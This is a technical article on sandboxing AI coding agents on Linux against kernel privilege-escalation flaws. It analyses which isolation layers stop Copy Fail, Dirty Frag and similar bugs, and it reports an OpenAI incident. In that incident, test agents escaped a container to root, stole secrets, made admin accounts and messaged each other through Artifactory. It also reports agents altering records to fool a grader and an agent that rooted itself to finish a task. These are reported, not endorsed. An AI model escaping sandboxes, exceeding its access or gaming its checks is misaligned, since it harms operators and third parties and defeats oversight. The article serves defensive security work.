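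Xint Code, which found the flaw, says it held the exploit back for a month and that the major distributions had released fixes by the time it published. Docker says most distributions had no fix ready at disclosure. Ubuntu's stopgap supports Docker's account, at least for one of the largest distributions.

### Why a file rule does not catch the write

Suppose the agent runs under its usual Landlock rules, and a command opens a program in /usr for reading. Both the ordinary permissions and Landlock allow this. The command then uses the open file with the encryption interface, and kernel code changes the file's cached contents. The command never opens the file for writing, so Landlock has no request to refuse.

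This follows from how Landlock works, but nobody appears to have published a test of Landlock against Copy Fail. It also fits Salaün's claims for Landlock, which concern only user-space applications (those that run outside the kernel). A read-only mount fails for the same reason as a Landlock rule, because the kernel enforces it only when a process makes an ordinary request to write.

Restricting what a command can read helps a little, because Copy Fail works only on files that the attacker can read. A command that cannot open anything in the developer's home folder cannot alter the shell's startup script there. But the agent needs to read /usr, which holds programs and libraries that nearly everything on the machine uses. By default, Claude Code and Codex let commands read almost the whole computer, which gives an attacker even more files to choose from.

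What the attacker gains depends on which process uses the altered file. If the agent runs an altered program, that program inherits the agent's Landlock domain and stays under its rules. If the developer's editor loads an altered library, the attacker's code runs in the editor, which has no Landlock domain. That code can read the letters and copy the login keys without becoming root. If a backup service running as root loads the same library, the attacker has root outside the sandbox.

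Copy Fail changes cached file contents but does not by itself give control of the kernel. It does not alter the kernel's code or its record of the Landlock domain. The agent's sandbox therefore keeps working throughout the attack, but the code that does the damage runs in another process.

### Testing each layer against Copy Fail

| Layer | Result | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock file rules | Did not stop the write | Every file the agent may read |
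| no_new_privs | Stopped only the published route to root | Altered files that unconfined processes use |
| Seccomp filter on the direct call to AF_ALG | Stopped the published route | An older system call that reaches the same interface |
| AppArmor or SELinux rule against AF_ALG | Stopped it | Nothing, where the rule was active |
| Container with Docker's old default settings | Did not stop the write | Files shared with the host and other containers |
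| Rootless container | Kept the published route from giving root on the host | Files shared with other containers |
| gVisor | Stopped it, according to the finders | Nothing known |
| MicroVM | Confined it to the guest | The guest itself, and anything the host shares with it |

The published exploit relies on the kernel to run the altered su as root. Under no_new_privs, the kernel would run it with the agent's own rights instead. An engineer who maintains the build machines of GNOME, a Linux desktop project, saw a similar effect in a lab test. According to dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), the altered su failed to become root while a debugging tool was attached, because the kernel then withholds a program's special rights.

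In both cases the altered copy is still in the cache. The next person to run su outside the sandbox would run the attacker's version, with su's full rights. In his second *Copy Fail* post (May 2026), Im corrects readers who had taken the published exploit to be the whole attack, explaining that programs like su are only one kind of target.

A seccomp filter can stop a process from opening AF_ALG sockets and reaching the faulty code through them. Im lists this as an effective control without qualification, but Docker's engineers found it harder than Im suggests.

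Docker's default seccomp filter had allowed AF_ALG, so Docker blocked it in version 29.4.2. An older Linux system call can also open the same interface, but it passes its arguments through memory, where seccomp cannot read them. Docker therefore blocked that call entirely, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs, including game software.

Version 29.4.3 allowed the older call again and added rules for AppArmor and SELinux. The kernel checks these security modules' rules when it creates the connection, whichever system call is used. On a host that runs neither module, a process can still reach AF_ALG through the older call. Landlock is also a security module, but no version of it so far has a rule for this interface.

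A coding agent's sandbox can probably use the stricter filter that Docker had to withdraw, unless the project involves 32-bit programs. Xint Code advises blocking AF_ALG for all untrusted workloads, even on patched kernels, since few such workloads need it.

The GNOME engineer ran the exploit in a rootless container on Fedora 43. The user inside the container became root there, but that root corresponded to an ordinary account on the host, with no access to the host's system files. The engineer first concluded that the attack had no effect outside the container, but partly withdrew this the next day because other containers built from the same image layers could run the altered files.

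Im went further in his second post, which used containers that were not rootless. He started from an unprivileged container on Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, and obtained root on the host. The container software had given each container read-only access to a program that the host runs as root, partly so that containers could share the page cache.

A rootless container avoids this only if more privileged processes never use the files that the container can read. Bubblewrap, which Claude Code and Codex use on Linux, is probably weaker here than a container with its own image, because sandboxed commands read the host's system files.

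gVisor and microVMs stopped the attack from reaching the host because the attacker's program was not using the host's kernel in the ordinary way. Im says gVisor does not share the host's page cache with the program, but he reports no separate test of it.

If a microVM's guest kernel contains the flaw, an attacker can become root inside the guest. CERT/CC says the attacker cannot use the flaw to move directly from the guest to the host, because the hardware keeps guest and host memory separate. E2B, a company that runs AI agents' code in microVMs, makes a broader claim about its own product in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why* (Srnka, 2026), which says its sandboxes were unaffected "by design". CERT/CC's reasoning supports that claim for the host and for other customers, but not necessarily for the inside of each sandbox.

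### Where Dirty Frag and Fragnesia differ

Dirty Frag combines two flaws in the kernel's networking code, one of them in the part that handles IPsec, a standard for encrypted network traffic. Paganini (2026) warns in *Dirty Frag* that machines whose administrators had disabled the module behind Copy Fail remained fully exposed. Docker's new rules against AF_ALG would not have helped either, because Dirty Frag does not use AF_ALG.

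Its disclosure also went worse. Hyunwoo Kim, who found the flaw, reported it to the kernel's developers on 30 April and planned to publish on 12 May, once patches were ready. According to LWN's *Dirty Frag*, the secrecy agreement broke down early, and Kim published the details with a working exploit before any patch existed. For a short time, fully updated machines were vulnerable unless their administrators had disabled the affected modules.

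Fragnesia is a separate bug in the same IPsec code. The kernel marks network data that shares memory with something else, such as a cached file, so that the decryption code copies the data before changing it. Debian's *CVE-2026-46300* explains that the kernel could lose this mark when it merged two pieces of data. The decryption code then changed the cached file directly.

Help Net Security's *Fragnesia* reports that William Bowling found the bug with the help of an AI auditing tool, and that in Kim's view one of the Dirty Frag patches had "accidentally activated" it. Administrators who had just patched Dirty Frag needed a further kernel fix. James (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, relays the finders' statement that disabling the affected modules works against both flaws, so administrators who had done that instead were already protected.

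Copy Fail needed no special rights, but Salaün counts Dirty Frag and Fragnesia among the flaws that attackers could exploit only with capabilities from a user namespace. Corgea, a security company, likewise says the machines exposed to Fragnesia are those that let untrusted code create user and network namespaces. A sandbox that stops its commands from creating user namespaces, as Landlock's ABI 12 or a strict seccomp filter can, should therefore block Fragnesia, even though its file rules cannot.

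The same ban does not reliably block Dirty Frag, because only one of its two flaws, the one in the IPsec code, needs a user namespace. According to Kim's write-up, the other flaw, in the code for the RxRPC network protocol, works without one wherever that module is available, as it is on Ubuntu. Kim combined the two because one may work where the other fails. To block Dirty Frag reliably, the administrator therefore has to patch the kernel or disable the affected modules.

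More kernel flaws followed over the summer. Ubuntu's *pedit COW kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* covers one of them and links to a June advisory for another, DirtyClone. Each time, administrators who rely on blocking the faulty interface have to identify it and block it before an attacker exploits it.

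## OpenAI, July 2026: agents that became root on their own test machine

On 19 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and become root on the host machine. OpenAI had not intended this, and described the event in a technical report on 26 August.

The activity came from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a weakness in software and write a working attack on it. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products. It also let some of them reason for far longer than they can for customers. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved.

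Each run had its own container without direct internet access. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI ran on its internal network. Artifactory could reach the internet, and agents had been attacking it since May to gain internet access.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents in these tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took credentials and private files. OpenAI treats the agents' actions against its own systems as a separate matter that did not contribute to that intrusion.

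### A flaw that already had a fix

The kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362, is a memory-corruption bug in the networking code. Its official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026), dates from 4 July, 15 days before the agents used the flaw. The record rates the severity at 7.8 out of 10 and lists an ordinary account on the machine as the only access an attacker needs.

Fixes reached some users before others. On 8 July, Debian's *CVE-2026-53362* listed a repaired kernel for one supported release, while the previous release was still on version 6.1.176 and needed 6.1.177 for the fix. OpenAI does not say which distribution its machine ran. OpenAI may have been slow to install a fix, or its supplier may not have provided one yet.

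The agents noticed that their machine's kernel had the flaw, fetched a published exploit and adapted it. On 27 August, the day after OpenAI's account appeared, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and asked organisations to patch it by 30 August. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems* found no other reports of attackers using the flaw.

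According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents exploited the host's kernel to become root in the machine's initial namespace. They were therefore root outside the container. Since the flaw corrupts kernel memory, they probably had some control of the kernel as well.

### Which access came from root

The agents reached much more than one machine that day, but not all of it through root.

| What the agents obtained on 19 July | Time (UTC) | How, according to OpenAI |
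|---|---|---|
| Tokens for the system that builds software for the test environment, and 956 stored secrets | 14:43 | Tokens from the disk of a compromised machine; cloud credentials for the secrets |
| Root on the machine under an Artifactory container | 15:59 | The kernel flaw |
| Access to other parts of the connected environment | Not given | Root on that machine |
| A privileged container in the cluster | 16:35 | Tokens issued through a compromised cluster identity |
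| An administrator account on Artifactory | 16:48 | Not stated; probably a stolen signing key |
| Load balancers open to the internet | Not given | Stolen service credentials |

OpenAI clearly attributes only the second and third rows to the kernel flaw. It does not describe how the agents moved on from the first machine. In general, root can read the memory and disk of every container on a machine. That includes the tokens the containers use to identify themselves to other services, which accept a stolen token like any other.

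The agents read the secrets before they became root. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports 956 secrets, including sensor credentials from OpenAI's monitoring tool. Both details match OpenAI's timeline, which also lists master keys for Artifactory. According to the timeline, the agents read the secrets 76 minutes before the recorded kernel exploit, so that exploit cannot have opened the secret store. OpenAI does not explain how the agents had compromised the machine that held the tokens.

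The Artifactory administrator account probably belongs to a separate run. In that run, a different unreleased model from the same family as OpenAI's Astra found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen. Those agents had left it in part of Artifactory's storage that anyone with access to the service could read without logging in. The model's agents used the key to issue themselves new administrator credentials. They did not need root to do this.

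The agents became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster, which let them start containers on its machines and give those containers access to the machines' disks. It is unclear which run led to this, because OpenAI attributes it to "this escalation" directly after describing the separate run, and the phrase could refer to either. The privileged container came 36 minutes after the agents became root, but OpenAI attributes it to cluster tokens. Root access may have supplied the identity behind those tokens, though OpenAI does not say so.

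The agents used other stolen tokens to create load balancers, which pass incoming traffic to internal machines. The load balancers may have exposed a small part of the test environment to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the July events did not affect customer data.

There is little outside evidence about 19 July, and the public account of the kernel exploit is OpenAI's own. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its key findings. It also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent review, but limited their review to 7–13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

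### Five and a half hours from alert to shutdown

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, almost four hours before the agents became root. It had detected unusual calls to identity services from accounts connected with Artifactory. Staff later traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. By then the agents had read the secrets, become root and started containers in the cluster. One of them had solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

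The use of credentials triggered the alert. OpenAI mentions no alert from the kernel exploit, and it has since begun adding sensors to host machines to detect privilege escalation.

On 27 June, responders to an earlier alert found agents using Artifactory to move through the network, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 1 July, according to The Stack, a technology news site, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj warned a conference that models might try to get root or exploit a kernel flaw, whether or not anyone intended an attack.

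Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely, wiped the machines it knew to be compromised and began rebuilding the cluster. It cut the test environment off from Artifactory and at first denied all its workloads outbound network access. By 25 July, it had stopped all use and training of the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

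### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires risky or untrusted code from its models to run in virtual machines. Separate layers at the sandbox and the cluster restrict network access, and a compromised workload should not be able to change either layer. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the shared services that the agents can still reach, because the agents could get around the network restrictions through Artifactory.

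OpenAI has extended its monitoring of the models' written reasoning to all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face intrusion, but does not claim the same for the kernel exploit.

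OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming in their threat models that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or proceeds one step at a time. Agents can work in parallel, keep going across separate tasks and share what they find. They can also combine weaknesses that look minor on their own. OpenAI therefore recommends several independent controls for each security goal, and protection for the controls themselves, since agents may attack those too. It also recommends repeated testing, because a system that was secure last month may have changed.

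This is sensible, but OpenAI's emphasis on agents that find new flaws suits the Artifactory case better than the kernel case, because the kernel flaw was public and had a fix. OpenAI's plan includes finding and repairing vulnerabilities but sets no deadline for installing published kernel updates.

### What carries over to Landlock

The barrier that failed was a container, and OpenAI does not mention Landlock. The case therefore does not show whether Landlock's file rules hold against root.

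The incident is still relevant to Landlock, which depends on the host's kernel just as a container does. On a laptop with the same unpatched kernel, neither Landlock's file rules nor no_new_privs would have stopped the exploit. Banning user namespaces would not have stopped it either, because triggering the flaw takes no special capability. A flaw that corrupts kernel memory may, unlike Copy Fail, let the attacker remove the Landlock domain itself.

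In Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*, the security company Depthfirst warns that containers are no longer a security boundary, partly because Linux distributions are slow to deliver fixes. Experts cited in the article recommend microVMs for untrusted work.

The agents escaped from one of Artifactory's containers, so they were apparently already running code inside that service. Landlock rules on an agent's process would not have applied to that code. The rules could have blocked the connection to Artifactory, but the agents needed it to install software.

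Other features of the case apply less readily to a developer's laptop. OpenAI had told these agents to write exploits, removed its usual safeguards and given them tasks that may have been impossible. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it normally uses with Codex could cut attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than 1% of the earlier rate. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but it is OpenAI's own measurement and doesn't show how an agent would behave after reading instructions an attacker had planted.

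Agents can seek root even when their task has nothing to do with hacking. During training, OpenAI asked one agent to publish a post on a test website with a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, used them to give itself root, and changed the time. It received a reward for completing the task, which could teach a model to do the same again.

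### Limiting the damage after root

Updating the kernel promptly would have stopped this exploit. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) reports that, after a later search for kernel flaws, OpenAI advised treating any low-privileged account on an unpatched system as equivalent to root access for a well-resourced attacker. But an update would not have protected the 956 secrets, because the agents read them before they used the exploit.

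**Fewer and narrower credentials.** A machine that untrusted code could reach held tokens for OpenAI's software build system, and the agents' cloud credentials opened a store with hundreds of secrets. If each credential had covered only the few secrets its job required, the agents would have gained much less. Short lifetimes would have helped with stolen tokens, but not with the Artifactory signing key, because whoever holds that key can issue new tokens. Wiping a machine doesn't solve this either. The owner has to replace the key, and OpenAI discovered the theft too late to do that before the separate run.

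On 9 July, an agent became root on the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls, which were outside the machine, blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through Artifactory, a service the controls permitted. The load balancers of 19 July showed a second weakness, in that credentials found inside the environment were enough to open a new path from the internet. Machines that the network is meant to contain should therefore not have the right to change it.

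An attacker with root can switch off a sensor on the machine and edit the logs there. A log on another system helps only if the machine it describes can add entries but not change or delete them. The stolen sensor credentials might have let the agents interfere with monitoring more widely, though OpenAI reports no sign that they used them. In the ExploitGym tests, agents tried to alter records of their actions to fool the automatic grader. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use.

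OpenAI's timeline also lists the deletion of the agents' containers and storage volumes at 17:11, 26 minutes before staff began stopping the runs, but does not identify who deleted them. If the agents did, investigators would have needed records from outside those containers to learn what had run in them.

If staff had applied the new 30-minute rule to the 12:03 alert, they would have paused the runs at about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But they would first have had to identify the responsible runs, and the alert listed only Artifactory roles. Such a rule works only if responders can trace a credential to the job using it, or are willing to stop every job that might be using it.

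## How hard it is for AI systems to gain root

By March 2026, models could escape from badly configured containers but failed at the hardest cases. In July, OpenAI's agents gained root using someone else's published exploit. By October, an unreleased OpenAI model was writing its own exploits for hundreds of kernel flaws.

### Container escapes in March 2026

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested whether AI models could break out of containers (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*). Of the 18 tasks in their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, four involve orchestration (the software that manages containers across machines), eight involve the container software and its settings, and six involve the host's kernel.

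For each task, the researchers put a container inside a virtual machine and hid a short text in a file on the virtual machine, outside the container. A model that escaped the container could read the text but was still cut off from the researchers' computers. The model could run commands in the container, in most tasks as root, but had no web search. The researchers told it to escape but not which weakness they had left open. Each of the nine models had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt.

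A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need. The last column gives the March results of the two best models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Typical weakness | Success of the two best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | The container can reach Docker's socket, or has nearly all of root's powers on the host | High |
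| 3 | 7 | The container has one dangerous capability, or the kernel has a well-known flaw | 40% |
| 4–5 | 5 | A complex flaw in the kernel or the orchestration software | None |

Even in March, the models had some success against the kernel. Only two of the six kernel tasks are at levels 4 and 5, and Dirty Pipe, the 2022 flaw that resembles Copy Fail, is at level 3.

Three of the tasks give the container a single dangerous capability, such as loading kernel modules. A developer who starts an agent as root without dropping capabilities makes the same mistake on a larger scale. In one run, Opus 4.5 noticed that its container could ignore read permissions and used this to read the hidden text on the host. It needed 47 tool calls, including several failed attempts at other routes.

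Across all 18 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts. Marchand and colleagues report a success rate of 49% for Opus 4.5 in their main results and 56% in a later comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, succeeded in 18%. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker can afford to repeat them.

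Telling Opus 4.5 which weakness to use roughly doubled its success on hard tasks, but the same hint barely helped GPT-5. So finding the weakness was a large part of the difficulty for Opus 4.5. An attacker who already knows about an unpatched flaw could remove that part by telling the model about it.

Some low scores reflect reluctance as well as lack of skill. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of its attempts, although it is newer than GPT-5. It stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures, and it wrote something that looked like a refusal in almost half of all attempts. This reluctance does little to protect a machine, since an attacker can choose another model.

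During development, models also found four ways out of the container that the researchers had not intended. Two relied on default login credentials for the virtual machine, and two used a different kernel flaw from the one being tested. Blocking one known route therefore doesn't show that a container is secure.

### What changed by the spring

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. Marchand and colleagues added this result to their paper because the March figures were out of date within two months. They gave the newer models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the earlier limit, so some of the improvement may come from the higher limit.

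Mythos Preview failed in 14 of its 90 attempts, and in all 14 it had made the container or the virtual machine unresponsive. When the whole virtual machine stopped responding, the cause was typically a kernel exploit. On a real machine, a crash would usually end the attack and might alert the owner.

These success rates don't measure how often an agent would escape from a well-maintained machine. The researchers installed every weakness on purpose, each had a published exploit, and nobody was monitoring the containers. Some of the kernels date from 2016. They did not test Landlock, but their tasks with Docker's socket and excess capabilities resemble mistakes a developer could make with any sandbox.

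Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could also find new flaws. Without human help, it developed exploits that gave an ordinary user root on Linux and other systems. It also wrote a web browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped both the page-rendering process and the operating system's sandbox. The attack that a coding agent's sandbox has to stop is more like this browser exploit than a container escape.

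By then, people could not check results as fast as the models produced them. InfoQ (2026) reported in April that Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, had several hundred kernel crashes he had not had time to validate. He did not send them to the kernel's maintainers, because an unconfirmed report takes up a maintainer's time and may turn out to be wrong.

### OpenAI's search for root exploits

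OpenAI automated much of this checking. In June, its GPT-5.5-Cyber model developed 24 exploits that gave an ordinary Linux user root, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. iTnews reports that a July run with GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 distinct flaws of this kind. In mid-October, an unreleased OpenAI model found 948 in the latest kernel.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how the October run narrowed its results:

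1. One group of agents picked out the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach. This came to about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel.
2. A second group examined that code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
3. Other agents tried to trigger each one in an isolated virtual machine. In 30 hours they reproduced 1,724 of them, or about 75%.
4. Exploit-writing agents worked on the most promising flaws, using machines with a common distribution's standard protections switched on. They produced 1,169 working root exploits, as well as 291 programs that leaked information.
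5. OpenAI grouped exploits that relied on the same flaw, which left 948 distinct flaws. It generated a patch for each.

The agents couldn't reproduce 584 of the candidates. According to TechRadar, incorrect analysis by the model explained only about 3% of these failures. The other candidates may include real flaws that are hard to trigger.

In an early run, OpenAI's agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 had reached root through an unknown flaw other than the assigned one. Such an exploit still gives an attacker root, but the count of distinct flaws would be wrong, and patching the assigned flaw would not stop the exploit. OpenAI therefore tightened the instructions and added an independent check.

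| Run | Target | Result | Cost in API credits | Cost each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, GPT-5.6 Sol | Linux kernel | 166 flaws | $513,690 | About $3,090 |
| October, unreleased model | Latest kernel on a stock desktop system | 948 flaws | $1,213,430 | About $1,280 |
| Separate test | A Linux version that exposes less code to attack | 21 exploits | About $32,936 | About $1,570 |

The last row comes from Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026). All three costs cover only model usage credits, not the wages of the people who built the system and reviewed its findings.

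OpenAI compared the cost of the October run with the prizes in two hacking contests. Pwn2Own has paid $20,000 for a Linux root exploit, and TyphoonPWN has offered $70,000. At those rates the 948 flaws would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, or 16 to 55 times what the run cost. The comparison shows how cheap a single exploit has become, but the totals mean little because the contests set those prizes when such exploits were rare, and no organiser would pay the same amount for each of hundreds of them.

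Outsiders can't yet repeat the work. OpenAI has not named the model or the distribution, and for safety reasons it has withheld ten exploitation techniques that it describes as new. It says outside specialists in kernel exploitation had not seen them before. TechRadar said the report reads partly like "guerilla marketing" for a future product. The kernel's developers can judge the findings better than outsiders, because OpenAI has sent them hundreds of reports and patches. Other people had also found many of the same flaws independently, so at least a large share of the reported flaws are probably real.

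### How a sandbox changes the target

For its October run, OpenAI assumed an attacker with an ordinary account on a stock desktop system. A program run from such an account can make any system call the distribution allows ordinary users. A well-made sandbox allows fewer, so a command inside it could not reach some of the 948 flaws.

Press accounts of the search don't report how many of the flaws would remain exploitable under Landlock with a strict seccomp filter. Landlock's file rules alone would probably block few of them. Seccomp should block more, but how many more depends on where the flaws are.

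OpenAI's separate test on a reduced version of Linux comes closest to showing whether exposing less code makes root more expensive to gain. Each exploit cost about a fifth more than a distinct flaw did in the main run, so the difference was not large. OpenAI spent less than 3% as much on this test, so there may be more exploits than the 21 it found. A small search may also find the easiest flaws first, in which case later ones would have cost more.

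Infobae reports that kernelCTF, Google's bounty programme for Linux kernel exploits, had accepted 26 exploits of this kind in 2026. OpenAI estimates that its 21 could have earned about $1.5 million there if the programme had accepted them.

Some flaws are in code that no practical filter can block. In June, the security company Qualys used Mythos Preview to find a nine-year-old flaw in XFS, a widely used Linux file system, and to produce a working root exploit. Callahan writes in *RefluXFS* that the standard hardening measures don't stop the exploit, and that administrators have to install a new kernel and restart. A coding agent has to read and write files, so on a machine that uses XFS, its sandbox must leave at least part of the XFS code exposed.

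### What dropping a capability prevents

XBOW, a company that builds AI for finding security flaws, discovered one in code for IBM mainframes that lets virtual machines exchange data through shared memory. Exploiting it requires CAP_NET_ADMIN, the capability for managing the machine's network. Cybernews reports that few people had examined this code because it did not run on ordinary computers. Recent kernels added a software substitute for the mainframe hardware, so the code now runs on ordinary computers too.

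On a mainframe, the hardware enforces the limits of the shared memory. NVD's *CVE-2026-72018 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, explains that the software substitute copied data without checking those limits. An attacker could therefore overwrite 16 bytes of kernel memory next to the shared area. Human reviewers had considered 16 bytes too few to be useful, but XBOW's system used them to gain root access. The kernel's developers fixed the flaw in July.

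The attacker must hold CAP_NET_ADMIN on the machine itself. If the developer starts the agent as root but leaves it only the capability for reserved ports, the agent can't use this flaw. An attacker in a container that keeps CAP_NET_ADMIN to set up its network could take over the host. This requirement may explain why Red Hat's *Bug 2516386 (CVE-2026-72018)* (2026) rates the flaw as medium, while OSV's *CVE-2026-72018* (2026) rates it high, at 7.8 out of 10.

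Dropping CAP_NET_ADMIN isn't enough to block every exploit of networking code. The Hacker News' *New OVSwrap Linux Kernel Flaw Lets Local Users Gain Root* (2026) describes a flaw in Open vSwitch, a kernel component that connects virtual machines and containers. Exploiting it also requires CAP_NET_ADMIN, but holding that capability only within a new user namespace is enough, so the sandbox would have to stop the agent from creating user namespaces as well.

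OVSwrap's public exploit gains root by changing a process's credentials in kernel memory, so an attacker who uses it may be able to remove the Landlock domain too.

### Whether patching makes root scarcer

If AI tools keep finding the same flaws, repairing them should eventually leave attackers with fewer. By the end of OpenAI's ten-day October run, other contributors had already repaired 61 of the 948 flaws in the main kernel, were preparing patches for another 43, and were discussing 299 in public. Together these are about 43% of OpenAI's total. With that much overlap, a repair probably often removes a flaw that some attacker would also have found.

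The overlap is evidence only about flaws that current tools can find, and a better model may find more. The October model found more than five times as many flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol had in July, even though the kernel's developers had spent three months making repairs.

When several groups find the same flaw, it is also harder to keep it secret until the fix is ready. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* attributes the early disclosure of Dirty Frag to "an unrelated third-party". Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, said in May that different groups were reporting the same problems within days of each other. Attackers may therefore find the same flaws just as quickly.

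Some repairs create new flaws. Linux Magazine's *Working Exploit for a Linux Kernel Flaw Made Public* describes one that the fix for Dirty Frag introduced. A working root exploit became public before anyone had fixed the new flaw, and TuxCare, a company that supplies Linux security updates, reproduced the attack on recent versions of AlmaLinux, Debian and Ubuntu. Ordinary maintenance can also make an existing error dangerous. The error behind OVSwrap was harmless for about 13 years, until developers removed a size limit in March 2025 to make the software more reliable.

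Users also have to receive the fixes. OVSwrap's discoverer reported it on 19 June, and the fix appeared in the stable kernels on 24 July, four days before the public disclosure. The kernel's developers no longer maintain some older versions, including Linux 7.0, so users of those versions must rely on their distribution for the fix or move to a newer version. Cybernews reports that another flaw, which the security company Depthfirst disclosed in August, was still unfixed in the latest Ubuntu release when Depthfirst issued its warning about containers.

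A published patch also helps attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. OpenAI expects that within a few years even less capable models could turn such disclosures into exploits. Mass patching will probably make root harder to get on machines that are updated within days, but it may make it easier on machines that go months without updates, because each patch reveals another flaw that those machines still have.

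### Is an ordinary account as good as root?

Based on its search, OpenAI advises that ordinary accounts on unpatched systems are "functionally equivalent to root access for a well-resourced threat actor", iTnews reports.

The July incident supports this, since the agents needed only a known flaw and somebody else's exploit. OVSwrap does too, because its public exploit comes with data for about 800 kernel builds. An attacker with an ordinary account on a machine running one of those builds might not have to develop anything.

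Taken literally, the claim is too strong. A missing update doesn't always leave a flaw that leads to root, and an exploit may need a component that the machine doesn't have. Exploits can also fail or crash the machine, as Mythos Preview's did in the benchmark, whereas an administrator can just log in. A sandboxed command has access to less of the kernel than an account does. If a seccomp filter or a ban on user namespaces keeps the command from reaching the faulty code, the command can't use that flaw to gain root, even on an old kernel.

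In another respect the claim is too narrow, because it applies only to systems without the latest patches. OpenAI searched the newest kernel, and when the October run ended, 887 of the 948 flaws it found still had no fix in the main version. A fully updated machine could therefore have contained most of them, and an attacker who can pay for such a search has a good chance of becoming root on one. The separate test suggests that this may cost tens of thousands of dollars rather than a million, although OpenAI used a model that the public could not yet buy.

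Finding a way to gain root may not require large resources either. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* reports that Lee Jia Jie found a flaw in the kernel's network scheduling code that gives an attacker root. Lee found it with the help of AI during an internship at STAR Labs, a security company in Singapore, and had never worked on the Linux kernel.

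A coding agent can run a working exploit even if its model is too weak to find or exploit a flaw itself. An attacker can prepare the exploit elsewhere and hide it in a software package or in a script that the agent runs on instructions from a web page. OpenAI's rule is therefore a sensible assumption for an account that runs unreviewed commands, even when the machine is up to date. Installing updates still matters a great deal because it blocks the exploits that attackers can get for free.

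## Virtual machines as the outer wall: Claude Cowork and PwnEscape

Patching can't rule out a working root exploit, but the developer can run the agent in a virtual machine. A flaw such as OVSwrap then gives the attacker root only in the guest. The developer's letters and login keys are on the host, where root in the guest has no rights.

### What the guest's kernel cannot reach

A hypervisor is the software that creates virtual machines and keeps them apart. On Linux this is usually KVM, which is part of the host's kernel and relies on processor features. Memory addresses in a virtual machine go through two translations. The guest's kernel keeps tables that turn a program's addresses into locations in what looks like the machine's physical memory, and the host keeps further tables that turn those locations into real ones. An attacker who controls the guest's kernel can rewrite the guest's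 tables, but the host's tables still determine which real memory the guest can use.

The guest also needs a disk and a network card. A host process called a virtual machine monitor imitates these devices, often with help from the host's kernel. Firecracker, Amazon's open-source monitor for microVMs, imitates only a few devices, which leaves less code to attack.

An attacker with full control of the guest may still reach the host through a flaw in KVM, in the monitor, or in the host code that handles the guest's disk and network requests. They can also use anything the host deliberately shares with the guest, which requires no flaw on the host.

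Google's gVisor gives a program a separate kernel without a virtual machine. The kernel is written in Go, which prevents many memory errors. It runs as a restricted process on the host and makes only a small set of system calls to the host's kernel, so the confined program can't reach many of the flaws in Linux. An attacker who takes over gVisor's kernel controls only that restricted process and normally needs another flaw to go further. But gVisor still depends on the host's kernel to confine it, and programs that make many system calls run more slowly. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), the company uses gVisor on its own servers for code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service.

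### A disk that only guest root could see

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. Anthropic put it in a virtual machine because most of its users can't judge whether a shell command is safe. Even Claude Code's users, who are mostly programmers, approved about 93% of permission prompts.

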